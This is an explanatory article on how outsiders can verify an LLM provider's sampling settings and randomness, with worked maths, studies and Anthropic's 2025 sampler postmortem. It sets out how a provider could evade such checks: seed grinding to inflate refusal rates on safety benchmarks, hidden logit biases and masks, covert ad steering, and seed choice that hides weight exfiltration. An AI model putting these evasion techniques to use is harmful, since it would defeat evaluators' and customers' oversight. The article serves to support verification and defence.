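# Verifying sampling parameters and randomness in language model outputs

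## How scores become a token, and what a check of the scores leaves open

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token that could come next. A much smaller program, the sampler, then picks one using the scores, a few settings and usually some random numbers. Most users never see either program at work. They send a prompt to a company that runs the model on its own machines (the provider) and get text back.

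Researchers have built several ways for outsiders to check that a provider ran the model it advertised. Many of these check only the scores. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains why: computing the scores is the vast majority of the work, so a dishonest provider saves money by cheating there. But the sampler decides which token the user reads. Verifying sampling parameters and randomness means checking which settings the provider used, whether the token followed from them, and where the random numbers came from.

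### From text to scores

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains the arithmetic for readers outside machine learning. The model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers that summarizes the context. It then compares that list with a stored list for each of the tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. Each comparison produces a raw score, called the token's logit. Logits can be negative and need not sum to any fixed value. The whole computation from text to logits is called the forward pass. It involves no randomness, so the same weights, text and numerical conditions always give the same logits.

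The sampler picks a token, the serving program appends it to the text, and the next forward pass starts from the longer text. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds, and changing one token changes the input to every later round.

To draw at random, the sampler needs probabilities. The softmax function supplies them. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_V$ and a temperature $T$ above zero, token $i$ has probability

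$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Consider a vocabulary of just three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. The temperature alone changes their probabilities as follows:

| Temperature | Token A (logit 2) | Token B (logit 1) | Token C (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading token, and a high one spreads it out. The formula would divide by zero at a temperature of zero, so serving programs switch to greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest logit and uses no random numbers. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, does this for any temperature below 0.00001.

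### The settings, in the order in which they act

Temperature is only one of the decoding settings, the collective name for everything that governs the sampler apart from the random numbers. vLLM applies them in this order:

1. The allowed-token mask sets the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity, which gives it probability zero. Providers use masks to force an output into a format such as JSON. Banned words get the same treatment.
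2. A logit bias adds a fixed number to the logits of chosen tokens. A bias of +1 on token C lifts its probability at temperature 1 from 9% to 21%.
3. Penalties lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared, which discourages repetition.
4. Temperature divides every logit that remains.
5. Top-k keeps the k likeliest tokens. Top-p then keeps the smallest set of the likeliest survivors whose probabilities sum to at least p. (An optional filter, min-p, acts just before these and drops tokens that are far less likely than the leader.) The tokens left over share all the probability between them.
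6. The sampler draws one token.

The stop rule acts on the result, ending the answer when the model produces a special end token or a string that the user named in advance, or when the text reaches a length limit. nm-vllm's *Sampling Parameters*, the documentation of an offshoot of vLLM, lists stop strings, stop tokens and the maximum length alongside temperature and the random seed. A verifier should also group them together, because a provider can change what the user receives by cutting an answer short, without altering any logits.

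The order of the steps affects the output even when the settings are the same. Suppose the three tokens from the earlier example are sampled with temperature 2 and top-p 0.9. If temperature acts first, A and B together hold 81% of the probability, short of the required 90%, so C stays in and is chosen almost one time in five. If top-p acts first, it uses the probabilities for temperature 1, where A and B already hold 91%, so C is never chosen. The sampling algorithm in Karvonen and colleagues' paper applies top-k and top-p before temperature, while vLLM's code applies temperature first. Anyone declaring settings therefore has to name the program that applies them, and preferably its version.

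Some providers return log-probabilities along with the text. By default, vLLM computes log-probabilities from the raw logits, before applying the mask, bias, penalties and temperature. A customer who inspects these default values learns about the model's scores but nothing about what the sampler did next.

### Two ways to draw

Once the settings have done their work, the sampler has to turn probabilities into one token. The textbook method is inverse-CDF sampling (CDF stands for cumulative distribution function). The sampler adds up the probabilities in vocabulary order, draws a single number $u$ between 0 and 1, and returns the first token at which the running total exceeds it:

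$$F_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} p_j, \qquad \text{token} = \min\{\, i : F_i > u \,\}.$$

At temperature 1, the running totals for A, B and C are 0.665, 0.910 and 1. A draw of $u = 0.7$ falls between the first two totals, so it selects B. At temperature 0.5, the first total is 0.867, so the same draw selects A.

The other method is Gumbel-max sampling, and it needs one random number per token. For each token the sampler draws a uniform number $u_i$, converts it into noise of a particular shape, adds the noise to the logit and takes the highest total:

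$$g_i = -\log(-\log u_i), \qquad \text{token} = \arg\max_i \left( \frac{z_i}{T} + g_i \right).$$

A classical theorem shows that the winning token follows the softmax distribution exactly. *FlashSampling* (Ruiz, Qin and colleagues, 2026) stresses the practical benefit that the sampler never has to compute the probabilities. It can go through the logits once, keeping only the highest total so far, which suits graphics processors well. Masks and biases are easy to include because they only change the logits before the sampler adds the noise.

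Multiplying every total by $T$ leaves the winner the same, so one can equally compare $z_i + T g_i$. This form, which Karvonen and colleagues use, leaves the logits alone and lets temperature scale the noise, and it makes the effect of a setting easy to follow by hand. Suppose the noise for A, B and C comes out as 0.1, 1.5 and −0.3 (from uniform draws of about 0.40, 0.80 and 0.26). At temperature 1 the totals are

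- A: 2 + 0.1 = 2.1
- B: 1 + 1.5 = 2.5
- C: 0 − 0.3 = −0.3

and B wins. At temperature 0.5 the noise counts for half, the totals become 2.05, 1.75 and −0.15, and A wins. The logits and the random numbers have not moved. The crossover lies at a temperature of about 0.71, so someone who knows the noise and sees token B can conclude that the temperature was above that value, provided nothing else interfered. Someone who does not know the noise can conclude hardly anything, since every token in the table is possible at every temperature.

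The random numbers come from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that produces a stream of random-looking numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed gives the same stream, so the logits, the settings and the seed together determine the token. Same-seed replay relies on this repeatability.

It works only if both parties run the same drawing method. Karvonen and colleagues note that most modern engines use Gumbel-max, while some, including Hugging Face's library, use inverse-CDF sampling. Methods can also differ within one engine. vLLM has a faster sampler for some graphics processors, and according to a comment in its code, the outputs match those of the standard routine only statistically. The two routines draw from the same distribution but may return different tokens. The fast routine cannot handle a separate seed for each request, so vLLM falls back to the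 standard one when a user supplies a seed. Another comment in the same code describes requests without their own seed as "the common case", so for most traffic the noise comes from a generator that the customer neither sets nor sees.

### Why honest reruns differ

A verifier who repeats the computation with the same seed often won't get an exact match, because the computation isn't fully deterministic in practice. This happens even with greedy decoding, which needs no seed.

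*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Thinking Machines, reports the best-known measurement. The company ran the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different completions, although nobody had tampered with the runs, and the most common one occurred only 78 times. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed after the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", where 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

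The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded, but it evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A forward pass contains a very large number of long sums.

The order of additions changes between runs mainly because the batch size changes. Servers group together whatever requests happen to have arrived, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the low-level routines choose how to split up their sums according to the size of the batch. The same request therefore goes through a different order of additions at a busy moment than at a quiet one. Thinking Machines found that a common explanation, that parallel cores add their parts in whatever order they finish, is mostly wrong for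 language models. A forward pass normally contains no operation of that kind, and repeating one matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor gives identical bits every time. Nothing on the server is random, but the output a customer receives depends on other customers' traffic. In models that route each token to a few specialised sub-networks, the output can also change because other requests in the batch may compete for the same sub-network.

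The differences are in the last digits and matter only when two candidates are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the flips in greedy text to near-ties between the two top scores. Near-ties also occur in random draws. With the noise from the example and a temperature of 0.7, A's total is 2.07 and B's is 2.05, so an error of a few hundredths in either logit would change the token even with the right seed. After one flip the two texts diverge, so comparing them word by word is no longer useful.

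Engineers can remove this source of variation by writing routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size. With such batch-invariant routines, Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical completions out of 1,000. The routines were much slower at first. A test job on a smaller model took 26 seconds with standard vLLM, 55 with the batch-invariant routines, and 42 with a better attention routine. Since then, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has described batch-invariant routines with negligible overhead in a production model, and *Detent* (2026) makes multi-GPU servers batch-invariant at close to their normal speed. In vLLM, the operator has to turn the feature on, as vLLM's *Batch Invariance* explains.

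So by late 2026 much of this noise comes from the provider's own choices, but a mismatch still isn't always evidence of cheating. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bitwise identical reruns on identical inputs when the type of graphics processor, the software versions, the number format and the division of work between processors all match. Major updates to the low-level libraries, however, shifted the model's internal values by 1 to 5%. Karvonen and colleagues expect real deployments to go on mixing hardware and custom software, so a verifier has to tolerate some disagreement to protect honest providers, which also gives dishonest ones a little room to cheat.

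### What a proof of the scores leaves open

One of the few tools for checking the forward pass is the commitment. A commitment is a published value, typically a cryptographic hash, that fixes a secret, such as the model's weights, without revealing it, so the provider cannot swap the secret later. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) points out that a commitment ties the provider to particular weights, not to a product name, and does not stop the provider from trying many candidate values before publishing one.

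An activation fingerprint is a short summary of the model's internal values that the provider records during generation. A verifier who has the weights recomputes those values and checks them against the fingerprint. With the fingerprints of Karvonen and colleagues, a verifier needs only two output tokens to distinguish a 4-bit quantized model from the original almost without error.

The verifier can do this without generating the answer again by using prefill, which runs a finished text through the model in one parallel pass and returns the logits and internal values for every position. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput at three to five times that of token-by-token generation. A provider can also use prefill to pass off another model's text as its own model's. Where the weights are secret, a provider can instead offer a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true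 and reveals nothing else.

Suppose one of these methods works perfectly, and the user can be certain of the logits at every position of an answer. Three questions remain, and the cases in the following sections differ mainly in which of them they can answer:

1. Did the provider use the settings it declared?
2. Did it draw the token by the declared rule?
3. Who chose the random numbers?

Proving that the logits are correct does not verify the temperature, top-p, bias, stop rule or seed. The proof shows that, given this text, this model produces these logits, which depends only on the text and the weights. Prefill computes the model's true logits at each position of any text, even one that an employee typed by hand, so an honest proof exists for every possible text. Such a proof therefore cannot distinguish text produced by the declared sampler from any other text.

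Suppose the user knows for certain that the three tokens' logits were 2, 1 and 0, and the answer contains C. Every temperature above zero allows C, so the settings remain unknown. Suppose the user also learns that the temperature was 1 and no filter applied. An honest draw gives C 9% of the time, but a provider that chose C deliberately would leave the same evidence. If the provider then reveals a seed, and repeating the draw with it gives C, the arithmetic checks out. But a provider free to pick its own seed needs only about eleven attempts on average to find one that produces C.

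Karvonen and colleagues make the same objection to activation fingerprints, including their own. A fingerprint shows that some forward pass could have accompanied the text, but not that the model's sampler produced the text.

Greedy decoding is the exception because it uses no random numbers. If the provider has promised temperature zero with no bias or mask, the correct token is the one with the highest logit, so anyone who trusts the logits can check whether the answer contains it, except when the top logits are nearly tied. For other sampling methods, if the settings are public, certified logits can reveal some violations but can't prove that the provider sampled correctly. For example, under a promised top-k of 50, a token ranked 4,000th is a violation whatever the seed was. Certified logits are also useful because every stricter check of the sampler takes the logits as input.

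Proof systems differ in how they handle what a check of the scores leaves open. Lim and Yong's proof covers greedy selection, and they leave the decoding policy to a separate registry whose integrity someone else has to ensure. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) extends the proof to the draw and has the provider commit to the sampling rule, a sampling key, the program that builds token masks, and the stop rule, each separately from the weights. Song explicitly leaves out of scope a provider that tries many values of its own contribution to the randomness until it likes the result.

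## How far a provider can steer an output through decoding alone

A provider that computes every logit honestly, with fixed weights and a fixed prompt, can still influence the output by choosing the seed and decoding settings. Its influence depends mainly on how likely the model already was to produce the text the provider wants. The methods also differ in how much computation they need and in what a verifier could find afterwards.

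### Trying many seeds

Seed grinding means generating an answer with one seed after another and delivering only one that the provider likes. If an honest draw gives the wanted outcome with probability $p$, then at least one of $n$ independent tries gives it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

The outcome can be anything the provider can recognise in a finished answer, such as a refusal or a recommendation of a certain product. With $p = 0.05$ and 64 seeds, all the tries fail only 4% of the time, so the provider succeeds about 96% of the time. An answer that one customer in twenty would have received now reaches almost all of them. Rarer outcomes quickly become expensive:

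| Probability in an honest draw | Chance of success within 64 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 59 |
| 1% | 47% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | 0.006% | about 3 million |

In the 5% case, a provider that stops at the first success needs about 19 tries on average, so generating the answer takes roughly 19 times as much compute. But some grinding takes almost no extra compute. The logits for the first token depend only on the prompt, so a provider that only cares whether an answer opens with "Yes" or "No" can run one forward pass and test thousands of seeds against the same logits.

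Machine-learning researchers know a close relative of this procedure as best-of-n sampling, and mostly use it to improve answers. They draw n answers from a model, score each with a reward function and return the highest-scoring one. A provider can put any preference it likes in place of the reward. To measure how far the selection moves the model's behaviour, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ in an honest draw and $q(y)$ its probability after selection, the divergence is

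$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that $\log n - (n-1)/n$ is only an upper bound on the divergence for best-of-n, though papers had quoted it as the exact value for years. For n = 64 the bound is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.17 nats, so a typical delivered answer is at most about 24 times as likely under the selection as in an honest draw.

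A fair coin is a counterexample to the old claim. Someone who flips it n times and reports heads if any flip lands heads will almost always report heads, but the divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is close to exact when each possible answer is so improbable that n draws will almost certainly all differ, which is usual for long texts and moderate n. A provider with a yes-or-no preference shifts the distribution less. In the 5% example, stopping at the first success shifts it by 2.73 nats.

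Selecting among n tries also can't make any particular text more than n times as likely as it is in a single draw, because the text has only n chances to turn up. But the provider gets much of the benefit at small n. Beirami and colleagues show that the chosen answer beats a single honest draw, by the provider's own ranking, at most n/(n+1) of the time. That ceiling is 80% at n = 4 and 98.5% at n = 64. They also note that selecting a short block of text at a time, instead of a whole answer, generally achieves a similar trade-off with an n about ten times smaller.

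None of this shows in the delivered text. Every candidate is drawn from the true logits with the declared settings and a real seed, so it passes same-seed replay and its token probabilities fall in the usual range. The only evidence is in the discarded candidates, which the customer never sees. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which is about thieves sending a model's weights out through its answers, treats control of the randomness as a serious gap for the same reason. Someone who can select seeds can pass hidden information while keeping the likelihood of each token normal. The paper's guarantees therefore assume trusted random numbers (covered in the later section on beacons and verifiable functions) and a limited, auditable number of retries.

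Selection becomes visible across many answers. A customer who asked the same question twenty times would expect to see a 5% outcome once, but would see it about nineteen times. Few customers repeat a question that often, though, and those who do need to know the rate without selection to notice the difference.

### Adding a bias to chosen tokens

Changing the settings is much cheaper than grinding. If the provider adds a number $b$ to one token's logit, the exponential in the softmax formula multiplies by $e^b$ and the terms for all other tokens stay the same. The token's odds therefore multiply by $e^b$, and its probability changes from $p$ to

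$$p' = \frac{p\,e^b}{1-p+p\,e^b}.$$

A bias of 5 multiplies the odds by about 148. A token with a 1% chance has odds of 1 to 99, which become 148 to 99, or 60%. The starting probability makes a large difference:

| Starting probability | Bias of 2 | Bias of 5 | Bias of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 1.5% | 69% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0007% | 0.015% | 2.2% |

These figures are for temperature 1. vLLM applies the bias before temperature scaling, so a bias of 5 at temperature 0.5 has the effect of a bias of 10.

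The same logit bias can have very different effects at two places in one answer, because a word that fits one sentence may be absurd in the next. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) deals with this in a benign setting, where one fixed list of biases over the whole vocabulary adapts a model to a task. The size of a bias is a poor guide to its effect after the softmax, so the paper measures how much each token's log-probability shifts, averaged over the positions where the biased model produces that token.

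Grinding through 64 seeds raises the probability of outputting a 1% token to 47%, while adding a bias of 5 to the token's logit raises it to 60% with a single addition. Unlike grinding, the bias leaves evidence if the provider declares that it used no bias and reveals its seed. With Gumbel-max sampling, a verifier who repeats the draw on the unbiased logits will get a different token whenever the bias changed the result, which happens in 59% of draws in this example.

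### Forbidding tokens

The simplest way to steer with a mask is to remove a rival's name from the possible answers, which redistributes its probability among the remaining tokens. In the three-token example from the previous section, masking A at temperature 1 raises B's probability from 24.5% to 73%.

Masks also distort the output when nobody intends them to. A customer who asks for valid JSON might expect the model's usual answers minus the invalid ones. Statisticians call this conditioning, and a provider could do it by generating complete answers until one is valid. Serving programs use a faster method, which masks every token that would make a valid ending impossible and draws from the rest at each step. This guarantees that a finished answer is valid, but it ignores how likely the model was to reach a valid ending without the mask.

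Suppose the first token must be A or B. The model gives A a probability of 0.9 but follows it with a valid ending only 1% of the time. It gives B a probability of 0.1 and always follows it with a valid ending. Valid texts starting with A therefore have a total probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and those starting with B have 0.1. Conditioning on validity would choose A about 8% of the time. Masking allows both tokens at the first step, so it chooses A 90% of the time and then forces a valid ending. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar two-token construction to derive the KL divergence between the two distributions.

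Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, give the general rule. Let $\Phi(y)$ be the probability that the model, left to itself after token $y$, would finish with a valid text. Conditioning chooses $y$ with probability proportional to

$$p(y)\,\Phi(y),$$

whereas masking leaves out $\Phi$ and treats every allowed token as equally promising. The two agree only if $\Phi$ is the same for all the allowed tokens.

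This gives whoever designs the format some power over the output. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a format that accepts the string 00000 and any string of five binary digits that begins with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. If the model finds all 32 possible strings equally likely, conditioning gives each valid string a probability of 1/17. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because the model picks 0 as the first digit half the time and the mask then allows only zeros. The format alone therefore raises the probability of one chosen string from 1/32 to 1/2, without changing any of the model's logits.

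Özgü and colleagues measured the distortion with Mistral-7B, an open model. On 14 grammars for short logical formulas, the KL divergence between the conditioned and masked distributions ranged from 0.006 to 0.522 and averaged about 0.16. On four database queries, it ranged from 0.060 to 0.418. These figures probably understate the distortion because they cover only valid texts that the model produced in 1,000 unconstrained draws. They leave out any probability that masking moves to texts the model would hardly ever write.

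Nie and colleagues studied formats with few enough valid texts to list them all. They measured total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of outcomes (0.82 in the A and B example). For the open model Qwen3-8B, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 on JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid texts. It reached 0.996 on strings of balanced brackets, so the two distributions hardly overlapped. The bracket case is extreme because the model by itself would produce a valid string only about once in ten million attempts.

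Ordinary formatting requirements can push a model the same way. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, a 2026 paper, gives the example of a model that would naturally reply "The answer is 14." If the format requires an opening brace, the model has to continue from a beginning to which it assigned a very low probability. The paper shows that the distortion at each step grows as the total probability of the allowed tokens shrinks.

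Correcting the distortion exactly is impractical for general grammars. Nie and colleagues prove that computing $\Phi$ is at least as hard as a class of counting problems believed to be intractable. Approximating $\Phi$ can take little compute, however. Özgü and colleagues trained a small statistical model to estimate it from information that the masking program already keeps, and cut the average divergence on the 14 grammars from about 0.16 to 0.04. Generation took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 with plain masking. A method that corrects itself by repeated sampling took 16.6 seconds, and needed about 84 minutes for a single output on the full database grammar.

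"JSON mode" is therefore an incomplete declaration, because it fixes which texts are possible but not their probabilities. A provider could switch between plain masking and a corrected version without violating it. According to *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), the masked distribution depends only on the set of valid texts, so differently written grammars that accept the same texts give the same results. Song's zero-knowledge proof, discussed below, can tie a provider to a particular mask, but even an honestly applied mask distorts the model's probabilities.

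### Temperature, seeds and refusals

Temperature gives a provider less control over the output than logit bias does, because it cannot change how the model ranks tokens by likelihood. But when different kinds of answer are about equally likely, temperature and seed can determine which kind a customer gets. The best-documented example is whether the model refuses a request.

In *The Instability of Safety* (first posted December 2025, revised October 2026), Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two standard safety benchmarks to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

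Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. Changing only the seed often changed the label, and the table shows how often this happened at each temperature, averaged over the four models. The last column comes from a separate analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, in which a larger Llama model labelled the responses. It shows how often a single response matched the majority label of the five responses at that temperature.

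| Temperature | Requests whose label changed with the seed | Single response agrees with the majority (Llama 3.1 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 98.7% |
| 0.3 | 13.9% | 95.1% |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 92.8% |
| 1.0 | 19.4% | 90.3% |

When Larsen pooled all four temperatures, one response agreed with the majority of the 20 in 92.5% of cases.

At temperature zero, where the seed plays no part, some of the changes come from the rounding effects described in the previous section. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to only 17.6% of the requests. Other changes come from the labelling. For nine of 154 requests to which Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses, the judge still assigned mixed labels. Counting partial compliance as refusal lowers the average share of requests with changing labels from 24.9% to 11.4%. Instability also varied by subject in the separate Llama analysis, where 89% of the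 copyright requests and none of the self-harm requests were unstable. Larsen did not test much larger models, so it is unknown whether their results change as often.

For roughly three quarters of the requests, no combination of seed and temperature in the study changed the label. For the rest, a provider could have chosen the label by choosing the seed. A provider that tried more seeds could probably change the label on a larger share of requests, because 20 runs miss rare outcomes. An outcome with a 3% probability fails to appear in 20 draws more than half the time, but trying 64 seeds finds it 86% of the time.

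This is a particular problem for safety testing. Many benchmarks send each request once, and a provider that wanted a good score could discard responses until it got a refusal. Larsen recommends at least three samples per request, which protects an evaluator against bad luck but not against grinding, since the provider can grind each of the three.

### Guiding a frozen model towards a preference or an advertiser

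A fixed bias pushes just as hard where the word fits as where it doesn't. Researchers who want to steer a model without retraining it usually recompute the push at every step. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general form. If $r$ is a score for the text so far plus a candidate token $y$, and $w$ is the strength of the guidance, the new probability is

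$$p'(y) \propto p(y)\,\exp\big(w\,r\big).$$

This is a logit bias of $w\,r$ that varies by token and by step. Researchers developed such methods to make models more helpful or less harmful, but the formula works for any score, including one that reflects what an advertiser pays.

*AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) steers a model's output toward an advertised brand during decoding, without changing the weights of the underlying model, Qwen3-8B. The system first finds an ad that matches the user's question and stores the brand's name as a sequence of tokens. The model then generates text without bias until it happens to begin the name. If the next token also fits the name, the system adds a positive bias to the tokens that would continue it. A small trained network sets the strength of the bias at each step, and the bias stops when the name is complete or the text departs from it.

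The results can be hard to recognise as advertising. When a user asked about the base rate fallacy in politics, the answer ended with a reading list that put the sponsored site, FiveThirtyEight, beside Oxford University Press and the Brookings Institution. A language model graded the answers on six qualities, each out of 90 points. On shopping-related search queries, the versions of AdSteer scored between 77 and 84 for trust, while four methods that put ads in the prompt or insert them afterwards scored between 35 and 38. For naturalness, AdSteer scored between 73 and 76 and the other methods between 33 and 53. The grader found the ads about equally noticeable in both groups. AdSteer's advantage almost disappeared on ordinary chatbot questions, where its best version scored 74.1 overall and the best competitor scored 72.0.

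Every method in the comparison inserts ads, so these scores can't show how much inserting an ad worsens an answer. No humans graded the answers. It is also unclear whether AdSteer's results come from decoding alone. On humanities questions it used 236 input tokens on average, while a method that first writes an ad-free answer used 23, so AdSteer's prompts seem to have contained more than the user's question.

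Still, the design shows why this kind of steering is hard to detect. The bias affects only a few tokens in answers that averaged around 740 tokens on the humanities questions, and it acts only after the model has started the name without it. Any statistic averaged over the whole answer would barely change. A verifier who knew the random numbers could find the bias by repeating the draw for each token.

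### What the model almost never writes

All these methods amplify something the model already does, so they work poorly when the target text is very improbable. Grinding becomes impractical because it would take millions of tries.

Text quality limits how far a provider can steer an output with bias. Suppose a brand name is a single token with a probability of one in a million at every position of a 500-token answer. A constant bias of 7 raises this to about 0.1% per position, enough for the name to appear in 42% of answers, but at an arbitrary point and probably in the middle of an unrelated sentence. With a bias of 10, the name appears about 11 times per answer. With a bias of 14, it makes up more than half the text. More careful guidance allows stronger steering before the text degrades, but there is still a limit. In *LLMdoctor* (2026), a comparison method that steers by a reward score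 ran at strength 1.5 in the main test, but had to run at 0.4 in another "to avoid generating incoherent text".

*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) describes a case in which selecting among a model's outputs was not enough to steer them. Its system, MOSAIC, generates several candidate replies and picks one at random, with odds that favour replies the advertisers value. In tests with Llama 2 7B on 50 questions, each with two advertisers and 25 seeds, choosing among as many as 20 candidates from the plain model failed to raise the advertisers' reward, because the model almost never mentioned the brands. The system worked only when the prompt used to generate candidates included short descriptions of the advertisers. Four candidates generated this way came closer to the theoretical optimum than 20 generated without the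 descriptions.

A provider can also steer an output by changing the prompt, which can be very effective. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose a book using either a search engine with sponsored placements or a chatbot that promoted sponsored titles. The sponsored titles were selected at random. With the chatbot, 61.2% chose a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% with the search engine, and most participants noticed no steering. A provider that wants to promote something its model rarely mentions will therefore find it easier to add a hidden instruction than to tamper with the sampler. A sampler check doesn't verify the text fed to the model, so it can rule out a hidden instruction only if the customer also knows the full prompt.

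## A sampling fault in a live service: Anthropic in August and September 2025

In August 2025, a fault on some of Anthropic's servers excluded the most likely token from sampling, as a deliberate mask would have. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an engineering report from September 2025, explains how it happened. Anthropic makes the Claude models and serves them to its own customers, so every affected answer came from genuine Claude weights.

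### Three overlapping faults

Users began reporting worse answers in early August. At first Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. By late August the complaints were frequent enough that Anthropic investigated and found three separate faults.

The first fault was in routing, not in how tokens were chosen. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming feature, prompts of up to a million tokens. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change made it much more common, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others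 noticed nothing. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September and, according to a timeline by FAUN.dev, finished on the last platform, Amazon Bedrock, on 18 September.

The other two faults changed which tokens Claude produced. Both occurred on Google's TPU chips, one of three kinds of hardware that run Claude, and neither affected customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google.

| Fault | Model | Period in 2025 |
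|---|---|---|
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Lost top token | Haiku 3.5 (confirmed) | 25 or 26 August to 4 September |
| Lost top token | Opus 3 (suspected) | 25 or 26 August to 12 September |
| Lost top token | Sonnet 4 (possible, never reproduced) | from 25 or 26 August |

Anthropic gives both dates for the start of the last fault. It did not publish the share of traffic affected by either token fault, so the 16% figure applies only to the routing fault.

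The corrupted output came from a performance optimisation that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that hardly fitted the context. The answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. Karvonen and colleagues attribute these symptoms to the lost top token, but Anthropic's report traces them to this separate misconfiguration.

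### How the sampler lost the likeliest token

Anthropic samples with top-p, typically at 0.99 or 0.999, which requires ranking the tokens by probability. Claude models are too large for one chip, so the probabilities are spread across many chips, and sorting them all takes time. Anthropic therefore used an approximate top-k operation, which quickly finds the most likely tokens but can make mistakes among the least likely ones. These mistakes should do no harm, because the sampler would rarely pick those tokens anyway.

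The fault developed over nine months:

1. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU sampler sometimes dropped the likeliest token at temperature zero, where that token is the only correct choice. They added a workaround.
2. In August 2025, they traced this behaviour to a mismatch in number precision.
3. Later that month, they deployed a rewritten sampler that removed the mismatch. They also removed the workaround, believing that it no longer had a purpose.
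4. The workaround had been hiding a second fault, in the approximate top-k operation itself. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results, and the likeliest token could be missing from them.

The mismatch in step 2 happened because the model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format called bf16, while the TPU's vector processor works natively in 32 bits. To save time, the compiler (the program that translates code into chip instructions) was allowed to switch some operations to 32 bits and leave others in 16. As a result, two operations that should have identified the same token as most likely could identify different ones.

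A simplified example shows how a token can disappear this way. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.4010 and token B has 0.4002. In 32 bits, A has the higher probability. The 16-bit format keeps fewer than three significant digits, so both numbers round to 0.4004. If one operation computes a maximum of 0.4010 and the next uses the rounded values to keep only tokens that reach it, A is dropped because 0.4004 is less than 0.4010.

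The damage from losing a token depends on how much probability the model gave it. In the earlier three-token example, losing A leaves B and C, and either may be an acceptable word. But if a line of code needs a closing bracket and the model gives the bracket a probability of 98%, losing it forces the sampler to choose among the tokens that share the remaining 2%.

The fault was hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The result also changed with the operations that ran before or after, and with whether debugging tools were on. A small test program produced the error on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors. Since other customers' traffic helps determine the batch size, a customer who repeated a bad request could easily have received a good answer.

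Anthropic undid the change model by model, including on Sonnet 4 as a precaution. It then switched to an exact top-k operation, whose computing overhead had fallen a lot since the company chose the approximate one, and moved some more operations to 32 bits. The exact version can treat tokens near the top-p threshold slightly differently, so Anthropic said a few customers might want to retune their top-p value. The same declared setting can therefore have slightly different effects in two versions of a sampler, even when the newer version fixes a fault.

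### Why the company's tests missed it

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also made spot checks and tried changes on small groups of users. The benchmarks did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A benchmark that grades only the final answer gives full marks to a response that contains one odd token but still reaches the correct answer.

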